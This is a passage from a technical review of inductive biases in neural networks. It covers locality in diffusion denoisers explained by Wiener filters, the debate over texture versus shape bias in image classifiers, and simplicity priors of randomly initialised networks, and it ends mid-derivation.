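Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that networks learn locality from correlations between pixels. They start with linear denoisers, in which every output pixel is a weighted sum of the noisy input pixels. The best linear denoiser is the Wiener filter, which can be calculated from the training images.

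The derivation first subtracts the average image and then describes each image as a sum of principal components, the fixed patterns that also appeared in the linear theory of orientation sensitivity. Let a be the amount of one component in an image, and let λ² be the variance of a across the training set. Noise adds an independent error n with variance σ². The filter multiplies the noisy amount a + n by a gain g, and the expected squared error is

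E[(g(a + n) − a)²] = (1 − g)²λ² + g²σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

g = λ² / (λ² + σ²)

The filter therefore keeps components that vary much more than the noise and suppresses those that vary much less. Principal components are uncorrelated, and the noise is equally strong in all of them, so choosing the best gain for each one gives the best linear filter for the whole image.

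A two-pixel image shows how this produces reliance on a neighbour. Let each pixel have variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ. One principal component, in which both pixels are brighter or darker together, has variance 1 + ρ. The other, in which one is brighter and the other darker, has variance 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.9 and the noise variance is 1, the gains are 1.9/2.9 = 0.655 and 0.1/1.1 = 0.091. In terms of pixels, the weight on the pixel itself is half the sum of the gains, and the weight on its neighbour is half their difference.

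| Correlation | Noise variance | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on its neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The filter uses a neighbouring pixel only if the two pixels are correlated. It then relies on the neighbour almost as much as on the pixel itself when the noise is strong, and hardly at all when the noise is weak. In varied photographs, correlations are strongest between nearby pixels, so the filter is local even though the derivation does not involve convolution. The filter also becomes more local as the noise falls, a change in patch size that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure. For data whose variance follows a power law across spatial frequencies, a common approximation for photographs, *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026)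 shows that the filter keeps the same shape at every noise level, changing only in scale.

### Testing the prediction on trained networks

To see whether trained networks follow this prediction, Lukoianov and colleagues measured sensitivity fields, which show how strongly one output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, they compared a U-Net with a diffusion transformer, whose self-attention layers can combine any two parts of the image. In both networks, the field formed a compact area around the output pixel, shrank as the noise fell, and resembled the Wiener filter.

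This architecture swap suggests that locality doesn't require convolution, but the researchers made the comparison by eye. The fields also depended on the training procedure. When the researchers trained the networks to predict the noise instead of the clean image, the fields became much smaller at high noise levels. The two methods are equivalent in theory, and the researchers attribute the difference to numerical error.

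CelebA-HQ is a collection of face photographs in which every face has the same size and position. The fields of a U-Net trained on these images followed correlations across the face, for example between the two eyes, and were not local. Their shape depended on the location of the output pixel. A convolutional design therefore does not guarantee local fields when the data contain strong long-range correlations.

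In a more controlled data swap, Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint W-shaped tint to every CIFAR-10 image. The shape was fixed but its colour was random, so the average image did not change. They describe the edits as imperceptible. A U-Net trained from scratch on the edited images developed a W-shaped sensitivity field at low noise levels. Since the architecture was the same, the new pattern came from the data.

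The Wiener filter explains how such a faint edit can have an effect. In the weaker version of the edit, the strength of the tint in each colour channel was a random number between −1 and 1, multiplied by 0.1, which adds a variance of only about 0.003 to each pixel. But the pixels of the W all change together, so if there are 200 of them, the variance of the whole pattern is about 0.67. At a noise variance of 0.1, the gain for this pattern is 0.87. Spread over 200 pixels, that gain gives each pixel a weight of only about 0.004. The researchers plotted the square root of the sensitivities to make the W easier to see. The experiment is good evidence that data can create a non-local pattern, but the pattern may have little effect on any single pixel.

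The training procedure can also change the correlations a network learns from. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) calculates that masking during training weakens the correlations between pixels in the effective data, and so changes how much the denoiser relies on nearby pixels.

Pixel statistics also predict much of what generated images look like. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained a convolutional network and a diffusion transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 face photographs. Given the same starting noise, all four networks generated similar faces. A linear model that used only the average image and the correlations between pixels predicted much of this similarity. When the researchers divided the photographs so that the two sets differed in these statistics, the generated faces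 were much less similar.

Similar generated images can differ in ways that depend on the model's architecture. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that minor changes to a U-Net led to different images, even with the same CelebA training data and random seed.

### How well the rival formulas predict images

Lukoianov and colleagues also built their own formula, which averages training images, as Kamb and Ganguli's does, but uses the Wiener filter to decide which pixels to compare and does not include equivariance. They tested it against a trained U-Net on 128 images per data set. The comparison included a method by Niedoba and colleagues, from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, which uses patches whose shape is measured in a trained network. The table gives the mean r² for each method.

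| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Square patches from any location | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches with a measured shape | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Patches calculated from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second trained U-Net | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The formula that used patches calculated from the data performed best on all three data sets. Lukoianov and colleagues also say that the Wiener filter outperforms the earlier formulas, but on CIFAR-10 it does so only on squared error, not on r². Their own formula is sensitive to the threshold used to decide which pixels count. In a separate test of different thresholds, its r² on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.40 to 0.77.

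The 0.30 for square patches on CIFAR-10 is far below the 0.90 that Kamb and Ganguli reported. The two teams tested different trained networks with separate implementations, and one reports means while the other reports medians. Kamb and Ganguli's formula should also do well on their ResNet, because that network's architecture allows each output pixel to depend only on nearby input pixels.

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) found a smaller difference in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, where they independently reimplemented the formulas and tested them against a trained network with attention layers. On CIFAR-10, r² was 0.66 for Kamb and Ganguli's formula, 0.69 for Lukoianov and colleagues' and 0.72 for the Wiener filter. On animal faces, r² was 0.60 for square patches without equivariance, 0.38 for patches calculated from the data and 0.68 for the Wiener filter. The ranking of the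 patch formulas therefore depends on the implementation and the data set, and is weaker evidence about the source of locality than the W experiment.

The Wiener filter's results are more consistent, even though it uses only averages and correlations. But a second trained network matched the target far better than any formula did, with an r² of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, so correlations alone leave much of what networks learn unexplained.

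### Equivariance depends on both data and design

Lukoianov and colleagues' case is stronger for locality than for equivariance. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) considers a linear convolutional denoiser for images whose opposite edges join up. Because convolution shares weights, this network learns the same distribution as if its training set also contained every shifted copy of every image. Its equivariance is therefore a prior built into the architecture, and it cannot learn that eyes belong in a particular place even if all the training photographs show centred faces.

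Practical convolutional networks usually don't treat every position alike, because they surround the image with zeros. When a pixel's patch includes some of these zeros, the network has information about that pixel's position. In Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net, the output at every pixel could depend on the whole image, including the border, whereas in their ResNet the output at pixels near the centre could not depend on the border.

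This difference mattered only for some data. On CIFAR-10, a formula with equivariance, adjusted for the border, best described both networks. On CelebA, it still best described the ResNet, but a formula without equivariance described the U-Net better, with a median r² of 0.90. Facial features appear in similar places throughout CelebA, which the U-Net could learn but the ResNet could not.

Networks also don't need to be equivariant to produce similar images. Niedoba and colleagues point out that U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers are not equivariant, yet generate much the same images as convolutional networks. When they added shifted copies of the training images to one of the patch formulas, its predictions improved at low noise levels but not consistently at higher ones.

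### Locality from two sources at once

Designers can still impose locality on a network that would otherwise learn it from the data. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) studies generators in which each pixel takes one of a few values and noise replaces some of them at random. The researchers restricted convolutional networks to windows of 3, 5 or 7 pixels across and derived a formula for the best denoiser at each size. On CIFAR-10 images with eight possible values per pixel, the formula and the trained network agreed on the most likely value in 92% of cases with the smallest window and 82% with the largest. The researchers attribute the decline to the number of possible patches, which is already about 134 million for a 3-by-3 window. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) also modifies a U-Net to give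 it a chosen window size and exact equivariance.

These networks cannot use pixels outside their windows, whatever data they are trained on, so their locality is a prior built into the architecture. The limit affects what they learn only when the data would otherwise lead them to use a larger region. When Lukoianov and colleagues fitted square patches to their unrestricted U-Net on CIFAR-10, the patch width fell from 32 pixels to 3 over ten steps of generation. A 17-pixel limit like that of Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet would have constrained only the first five steps. The locality of a single network can therefore come from its architecture at high noise and from its training data at low noise.

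Forcing an image generator to rely on nearby pixels can help or harm it. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization in Diffusion Transformers* reports that restricting some attention layers to small windows improved generalisation, although the benefit depended on the windows' size and placement. However, *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* identifies a narrow range of noise levels at which local denoisers must fail for some data distributions.

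Evidence that networks can learn locality also comes from image classifiers. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to sort artificial images into two classes. Pixels were correlated over longer distances in one class than in the other. Every hidden unit received every pixel, so the architecture did not favour neighbouring pixels. After training, about half the units had large weights only in one small region of the image. In further experiments, these regions together covered the whole image, and the weights resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

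A control experiment appears to conflict with the Wiener account. Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images with ones that had exactly the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. The network classified them almost as well, but its units no longer concentrated on small regions, and their weights formed waves across the whole image. In this task, pairwise correlations were not enough to produce local units.

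The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of a network. Ingrosso and Goldt examined the weights of single hidden units, while Lukoianov and colleagues measured how an output pixel depends on the whole input. For data with the same statistics at every position, the principal components in the Wiener filter are waves that cross the whole image. When these waves are added with the right gains, they largely cancel far from the output pixel, so the filter relies on nearby pixels. Pairwise correlations can therefore make a denoiser local overall, but local hidden units may require other features of the data, such as sharp edges.

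## Texture or shape in image classifiers

An image classifier can recognize a cat by the shape of its body or the texture of its fur. In ordinary photographs, both clues point to the same answer, so the classifier's accuracy does not show which one it uses. From 2018, the dominant view was that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape, and researchers disagreed about whether the training photographs or the convolutions were responsible. Since 2025, some researchers have disputed that the networks rely more on texture at all.

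A bias toward shape or texture is harder to measure than one involving line orientation or locality. Orientation is an angle and locality is a distance in pixels, but no accepted formula separates a cat's shape from its texture. A flaw in the test pictures can therefore be mistaken for a bias in the network.

### Pictures with conflicting cues

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), a paper on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test, which most later work either uses or criticises. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. From 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, they made 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. For objects without a distinctive surface, such as bottles, they used a picture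 of many of the objects together as the texture.

The result of the test is a score called shape bias:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of pictures that a network or a person classifies by shape and T the number classified by texture. Answers that match neither do not count. People scored 95.9%. Among convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. All four had learned from the same photographs, so something besides the photographs must explain the gaps between them, but the generally low scores could come from either source.

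Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the bias toward texture came from the training photographs, because a network can classify many ImageNet images correctly without information about the whole object. They tested a version of ResNet-50 that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ignored their arrangement. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70% of the images. The researchers then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The patch-based network's top-five accuracy on these images was only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%.

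"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness" concludes that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". The paper's experiment shows that ResNet-50 can learn to classify by shape and that its preference changes with the data. The architecture could still favor texture, because even a network with a strong built-in preference for texture would have to learn shape if texture did not predict the label.

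The retrained network's preference for shape might also reflect its familiarity with repainted pictures, which make up the test. Geirhos and colleagues used different style-transfer methods for training and testing. They also ran a control without style transfer, in which they filled the silhouettes of objects with textures, and the retrained network still chose shape more often than the ordinary one. But the ordinary networks had a weaker texture bias on these pictures than in the main test, an early sign that the size of the preference depends on how researchers combine conflicting shapes and textures.

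### Crops, blur and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures with conflicting cues, labeled by shape in some runs and by texture in others. Their best-controlled pictures were Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a different, large letter, so shape and texture are both letters and differ only in scale. On these figures, both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples.

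Hermann and colleagues inferred that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet and not from the inductive biases of convolutional networks. The experiment does not fully support this inference, because only one cue predicted the labels in each run. A network may learn shape easily when only shape predicts the labels, yet still favour texture when both do. The result is still evidence against the simpler idea that convolution makes shape difficult to learn.

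They then looked for the part of ImageNet training that affects shape bias. In standard training, the program takes a random crop of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges it. A small crop of a cat may show plenty of fur but little of the outline. When the researchers always cropped from the centre instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and that of three other networks rose by 4.6 to 9.3 points.

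Altering the appearance of the images had a further effect. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 as Hermann and colleagues added one change after another. The second and third columns give the percentages of all test pictures that the network classified by shape and by texture.

| Training | By shape | By texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
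| + colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + alterations applied more often | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| + three times as much training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The first and last networks have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, yet one classifies mostly by texture and the other mostly by shape. The change lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points, which suggests that texture is useful for the ImageNet task.

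Architecture made less difference. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with self-attention, under the same training settings, changed its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. This fairly clean comparison is evidence against convolution as the specific cause of low shape bias. But each attention layer covered only a small neighbourhood, so the swap did not remove locality.

Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read shape or texture from the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The classifiers recovered shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%, but shape became harder to recover in the fully connected layers that follow. So AlexNet's convolutions keep the shape information, and its later layers make less use of it. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to recover than shape, at 80.9% against 66.2%.

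The training objective also had some influence, but part of its apparent effect came from data augmentation. A SimCLR network, which is trained to represent altered copies of an image alike, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. SimCLR's alterations include colour distortion and blur. When the researchers combined these with ordinary labels, shape bias was 40.4%, so the increase did not require the new objective. Higher learning rates also led to more shape bias.

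### Whether augmentation is data

Hermann and colleagues call the data the most important factor, although they mostly changed the augmentation and did not alter the photographs themselves. In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews, one reviewer questioned a similar inference in the abstract, which at that time attributed the difference between people and networks to data and not to "internal workings". The reviewer pointed out that the training objective also affected the bias and seems to be one of those workings. The final abstract uses the weaker phrase "not primarily".

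Augmentation normally counts as part of the training procedure because it leaves the raw photographs unchanged. But if a researcher cropped and blurred the photographs in advance and saved the results as a new data set, the network would receive the same inputs in the same order and end with the same weights. Whether the changes count as augmentation or as data therefore depends on when the computer makes them. For example, Geirhos and colleagues present the repainted photographs as a data set, while Hermann and colleagues call the same repainting augmentation.

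Augmentation changes the regularities in the images a network learns from, as using a different set of photographs would. Random crops make an object's outline a less reliable guide to its category, while colour distortion and noise make its surface less reliable. The resulting preference behaves like a data-inherited prior, but part of the regularity comes from the engineer's choice of augmentation. The texture bias of ImageNet-trained networks is therefore partly a result of how ImageNet images are usually cropped during training.

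One effect of augmentation does not fit this account. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, altered training images to imitate the development of human sight. The images were blurred, pale and low in contrast at the start of training and gradually became normal. On 1.5 million photographs, this raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 0.34 to between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings. The mildest setting also slightly improved accuracy. Shape bias rose substantially in eight other architectures too, including vision transformers. Reduced contrast contributed most. In a smaller experiment, shape bias was 0.73 with reduced contrast alone, 0.41 with blur alone and 0.85 with the full treatment.

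When Lu and colleagues then applied the same alterations in a random order, shape bias was lower than with the developmental order, especially in the middle and later parts of training. A set of images has no order, so this difference comes from the training procedure, regardless of how augmentation is classified.

They also found that a high score on the cue-conflict test does not guarantee that a network can recognise a shape as a whole. A second test used images in which elements of a natural scene together formed a simple shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of these images. One trained on repainted photographs identified it in only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias, and the best of the developmentally trained networks reached 36.2%.

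### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that its textures also contain colours and pieces of outline, that style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons showing object silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think of shape.

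This last flaw could by itself make a neutral network look biased toward texture. Suppose a network adds up evidence from all parts of the image and gives shape and texture equal weight, and the object fills 40% of the image. Texture evidence then comes from the whole image and shape evidence from only 40% of it, so the network will usually classify the image by its texture.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified photographs from 16 categories. The table gives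 accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
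| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Disrupting local shape reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy much more than removing texture did. A newer training recipe raised its accuracy on the finely shuffled images from 28% to 62%, with no change to the architecture. Burgert and colleagues suggest that stronger augmentation, stronger regularisation (measures that discourage a network from fitting its training images too closely) and longer training contributed. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, had a result close to that of humans. EfficientNet remained dependent on local shape, possibly because of its design, but the networks also differed in their training.

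The 80% and 28% figures are not directly comparable because the two alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained, on scales where an unaltered image scores 1. Smoothing left 0.52 of the texture, and the 6-by-6 shuffle left 0.18 of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore lose more from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. They report similar patterns with other ways of removing each cue, but acknowledge that no method removes one cue completely and leaves the rest intact. They also note that some modern augmentations resemble the test alterations, so part of the gain from newer training may come from familiarity with broken-up images.

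Texture matters more when the task is harder because the network has to distinguish many similar things. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, average retained accuracy was 62% with weakened texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Disrupting local shape still did more damage than weakening texture, and this held for 88% of the categories.

Some of the disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is about definitions. They define texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, which can include small shapes, such as the bottles in a crowd of bottles. Burgert and colleagues count these as shape. A network that recognises a cat from ears, eyes and bits of contour anywhere in the image could be "texture-biased" by the first definition and "shape-reliant" by the second. Both sets of results suggest that a standard ResNet-50 depends little on the overall arrangement of an object. It kept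 83% of its accuracy when the researchers shuffled nine large pieces.

Burgert and colleagues also compared kinds of images, using ResNet-50 throughout. Networks for ordinary photographs depended most on local shape. Those for medical images tended to depend on colour, although results varied. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy moderately for tissue samples and blood cells but little for images of the retina or skin. Networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the other two groups, and also lost accuracy without colour.

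This resembles a data swap, and it is strong evidence that a convolutional design does not fix which cue a network uses. But the categories changed along with the images. A field is recognisable mainly by its texture, so a network that identifies fields by texture may be using the only good cue it has rather than showing a default preference.

### Stripes, dots and the case for architecture

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the ICML conference, Kayyam (2026) trained networks on images in which shape and texture predict the label equally well, so a network could use either to classify them. Each image is 28 pixels wide and contains either a striped square or a dotted circle, with varying size and position. Kayyam trained four kinds of network from scratch on 5,000 of these images, without augmentation: a convolutional network, a vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron and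 a "sparse" convolutional network, in which only some units are active at a time.

All four networks solved the original task almost perfectly. When Kayyam swapped the textures, so that squares were dotted and circles striped, the networks' answers followed the texture and their accuracy by shape collapsed. The networks were also more accurate on images with only texture than on images with only shape. Kayyam concludes that texture bias comes from two features of the architecture, small receptive fields (the image regions that single units respond to) and pooling, and that more data or augmentation will not remove it.

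The experiment improves on its predecessors because the labels could not have favoured either cue, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The multilayer perceptron has neither convolution nor pooling, and Kayyam describes it as having "no spatial inductive bias". If it too does better with texture alone than with shape alone, as Kayyam reports for the networks in general, then doing better with texture does not require convolution. Convolution might still strengthen the preference for texture, but showing this would require comparing the size of the preference across the networks, using textures that are as easy to tell apart as the shapes.

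The stripes and dots were probably much easier to tell apart than the squares and circles. A square 12 pixels wide covers 144 pixels and a circle of the same width covers about 113, so the two shapes differ only in about 31 pixels at the corners, while stripes and dots can differ throughout the interior. Because size varies, the network also cannot identify the shape from the object's area. A learner that prefers whichever cue shows in more pixels would choose texture here, even if it had no preference for texture as such.

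The tests have a similar imbalance. In the texture-only images, the pattern fills all 784 pixels, more than five times as many as in a square 12 pixels wide, so the cue is stronger than it was in training. The shape-only images have a neutral surface that did not appear in training. Kayyam acknowledges that removing shape while keeping texture is harder than the reverse. The filled images are a way of dealing with this, but they bias the comparison between the two tests toward texture.

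The sparse network is better evidence that architecture matters. It used shape more than the ordinary convolutional network did, although the data, objective and training were the same. The improvement did not appear on textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The design's effect therefore seems to depend on the data, which would make it an interaction between architecture and data rather than a fixed architectural prior. The results of Lu and colleagues also count against Kayyam's claim that augmentation cannot help, since developmental training made a ResNet-50 with an unchanged architecture rely much more on shape in two different tests.

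*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) found that three vision transformers represented textures similarly to one another but differently from a convolutional network. This is a different kind of evidence that architecture has an influence, but the comparison included only one convolutional network, so a peculiarity of its training could also explain the difference. The way a network represents textures also doesn't determine how much it relies on them.

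### What the shape bias score leaves out

The shape bias score can mislead because it is a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a network that classifies 8% of pictures by shape and 2% by texture, and another that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture. Both have a shape bias of 0.8, but the first hardly recognises anything. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds that a model's score can rise without the model getting any better at using shape.

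Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated, and its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for ordinary training. The share of images it classified by shape was almost the same (14.2% against 13.5%), but the share it classified by texture was much lower (29.8% against 48.2%). That drop alone would have raised the shape bias to 13.5 / (13.5 + 29.8), or 31.2%, so the new objective mostly made the network worse at recognising textures. The augmentations in the earlier table did increase classification by shape, more than tripling its share.

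Kim and colleagues found a more extreme case when they gradually damaged trained networks by storing their weights with fewer and fewer bits. The shape bias score rose with the damage, but separate measurements showed that the networks were losing sensitivity to both shape and texture. Someone who looked only at the score would have concluded that coarser weights give a network a preference for shape.

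The result also depends on which answers are allowed. The networks classify images into 1,000 categories, but the cue-conflict test uses only 16. Kim and colleagues report that, with 16 categories, convolutional networks on average identified the shape in 20% of the pictures and the texture in 30%. With all 1,000 allowed, the same networks identified the shape in 4% of the same pictures and the texture in 21%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 0.40 with 16 categories and 0.16 with all 1,000.

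The pictures are also hard for people to read. When 88 volunteers tried to name the cues, their agreement on the textures was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For shapes it was 0.73. Kim and colleagues therefore made a new set of separate shape and texture images, from ten categories with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture, on which agreement was 0.98 and 0.80. They measure sensitivity to each cue as

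sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct answer in the network's ranking of all categories for image i. A correct first choice counts 1, a correct second choice counts 1/2, and so on. Since shape and texture each have their own figure, a network can be good at both or at neither.

On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of the total sensitivity of a standard ResNet-50, so the network had practically no preference, whereas its texture preference on the cue-conflict pictures was 0.77. The new figure also depends on which categories the researchers chose, since the shape images show things like clocks and the texture images show things like strawberries. And because no image contains both cues, the test measures how well a network recognises each one, not which it follows when they disagree.

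### Agreeing on a measurement

The tests give different results partly because they measure different things. The cue-conflict test measures which cue prevails when shape and texture disagree. Suppression measures which cue a network needs to classify well. Kayyam's experiment measures which cue a network learns to use when either would be enough, a question that has its own theory. A network could classify well from shape alone or texture alone, and so pass both suppression tests, yet still classify by texture whenever the two conflict. These results would be consistent with each other, but they would not show a single "texture bias" that data or architecture could explain.

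Before researchers can settle the origin of a preference, they need to agree on what they mean by it and whether a small piece of outline counts as texture. They also need to report the use of each cue separately and match the cues in strength. Matching is the hardest part because a cue that is easy for one architecture may be hard for another. Adjusting the cues separately for each network would erase that difference, which may be the effect the researchers are looking for. A better design would use the same cues for every architecture, chosen so that a reference network learns each one equally fast on its own, and then train the architectures on images in which both cues predict the label. Researchers could start with Navon figures.

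A flaw in a test can distort the score of every network tested, but it is less likely to explain a large difference between two networks with the same architecture, particularly when the number of correct shape answers also rises. By that standard, the images used to train a classifier, including any alterations engineers make to them, have a large effect on how much it uses shape. The evidence for a built-in preference for texture is much weaker, because the experiment meant to isolate it also made texture the easier cue.

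## The preference for simple functions

Several formulas measure how simple a function is, which makes a preference for simplicity easier to study than one for shape or texture. Neural networks usually learn fairly simple functions, even when far more complicated ones fit the training data equally well. The cause could be the architecture, if most settings of the weights compute simple functions, or gradient descent, if it reaches simple functions before complicated ones. The cause is relevant to which of two equally predictive cues a network learns to use, and to arguments about the goals that AI systems are likely to acquire.

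To study the architecture's contribution without gradient descent, researchers draw weights at random, record the function the network computes with them, and repeat this millions of times. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f).

### Measuring complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that produces its outputs. No procedure can calculate it in general, so researchers use substitutes such as Lempel-Ziv compression. They write the function's outputs in a fixed order as one string, and an algorithm builds a dictionary of the patterns in it. An irregular string of 128 bits needs a larger dictionary than a string of 128 zeros.

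If the inputs are continuous numbers, the function can also be written as a sum of waves. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, define complexity as the average frequency of these waves, weighted by their strength:

C = Σ k·aₖ / Σ aₖ

where aₖ is the strength of the wave with frequency k. A function with strength 8 at frequency 1 and strength 2 at frequency 6 has a complexity of 2. Exchanging the strengths raises it to 5. Across the random networks that they tested, this measure and the compression measure agreed closely.

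### Seven binary inputs

A function of seven binary inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of 128 input patterns, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If a learner knows the outputs for 64 patterns, 2^64 functions still fit. Under a uniform prior over functions, the learner can only guess the other 64 outputs, even if every known output is 0.

A prior that favours simple functions changes this, but only if it is strong enough. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, because each extra bit of description doubles the possibilities. Let the prior probability of each function be proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the preference. The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then

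P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

When α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. When α is smaller, complex functions dominate because there are so many of them.

To estimate roughly how much this preference matters, suppose the true function has a complexity of 20 on a scale from 0 to 128. A function unrelated to it matches all 64 known answers with probability 2^(−64), so the unrelated functions that fit together hold about 2^(−64) of the prior.

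| Strength α | Prior probability of the true function | Odds of the true function against unrelated ones that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 3 × 10^(−39) | 1 to 2 × 10^19 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10^(−23) | 1 to 3,500 |
| 1 | 7 × 10^(−9) | 140 billion to 1 |

When α is 0.5, the simplest function is 2^64 times as probable as the most complex one, but the learner still almost always picks a wrong function.

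### Predicting what a trained network learns

Mingard and colleagues measured the prior of a real network on this problem by drawing its weights 100 million times. The network was fully connected, with ten layers of 40 units. Each unit passed its weighted sum through tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

They varied the prior by changing σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights, from 1 to 8. With small weights, the network is in what physicists call the ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. Large weights put it in the chaotic regime, where each layer magnifies small differences until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs.

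At σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat, as in the bottom row of the table. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by so much that random draws mostly produced complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 patterns with a variant of SGD, stopped as soon as all 64 answers were right, and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of starting weights. When the target function was simple, the σ_w = 1 network made far fewer errors. It typically learned a function simpler than the target, whereas the σ_w = 8 network typically learned a more complex one. A preference for simplicity helps only when the target is simple, so the gap narrowed as the target became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

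Another experiment discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. For a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data, errors rose steadily as the limit rose. For the σ_w = 1 network, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference, because the network rarely learned a more complex function.

The next step was to predict the results of training without doing any. Let ε be the fraction of all 128 patterns on which a function disagrees with the target. The chance that it nevertheless fits m training examples is about

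(1 − ε)^m

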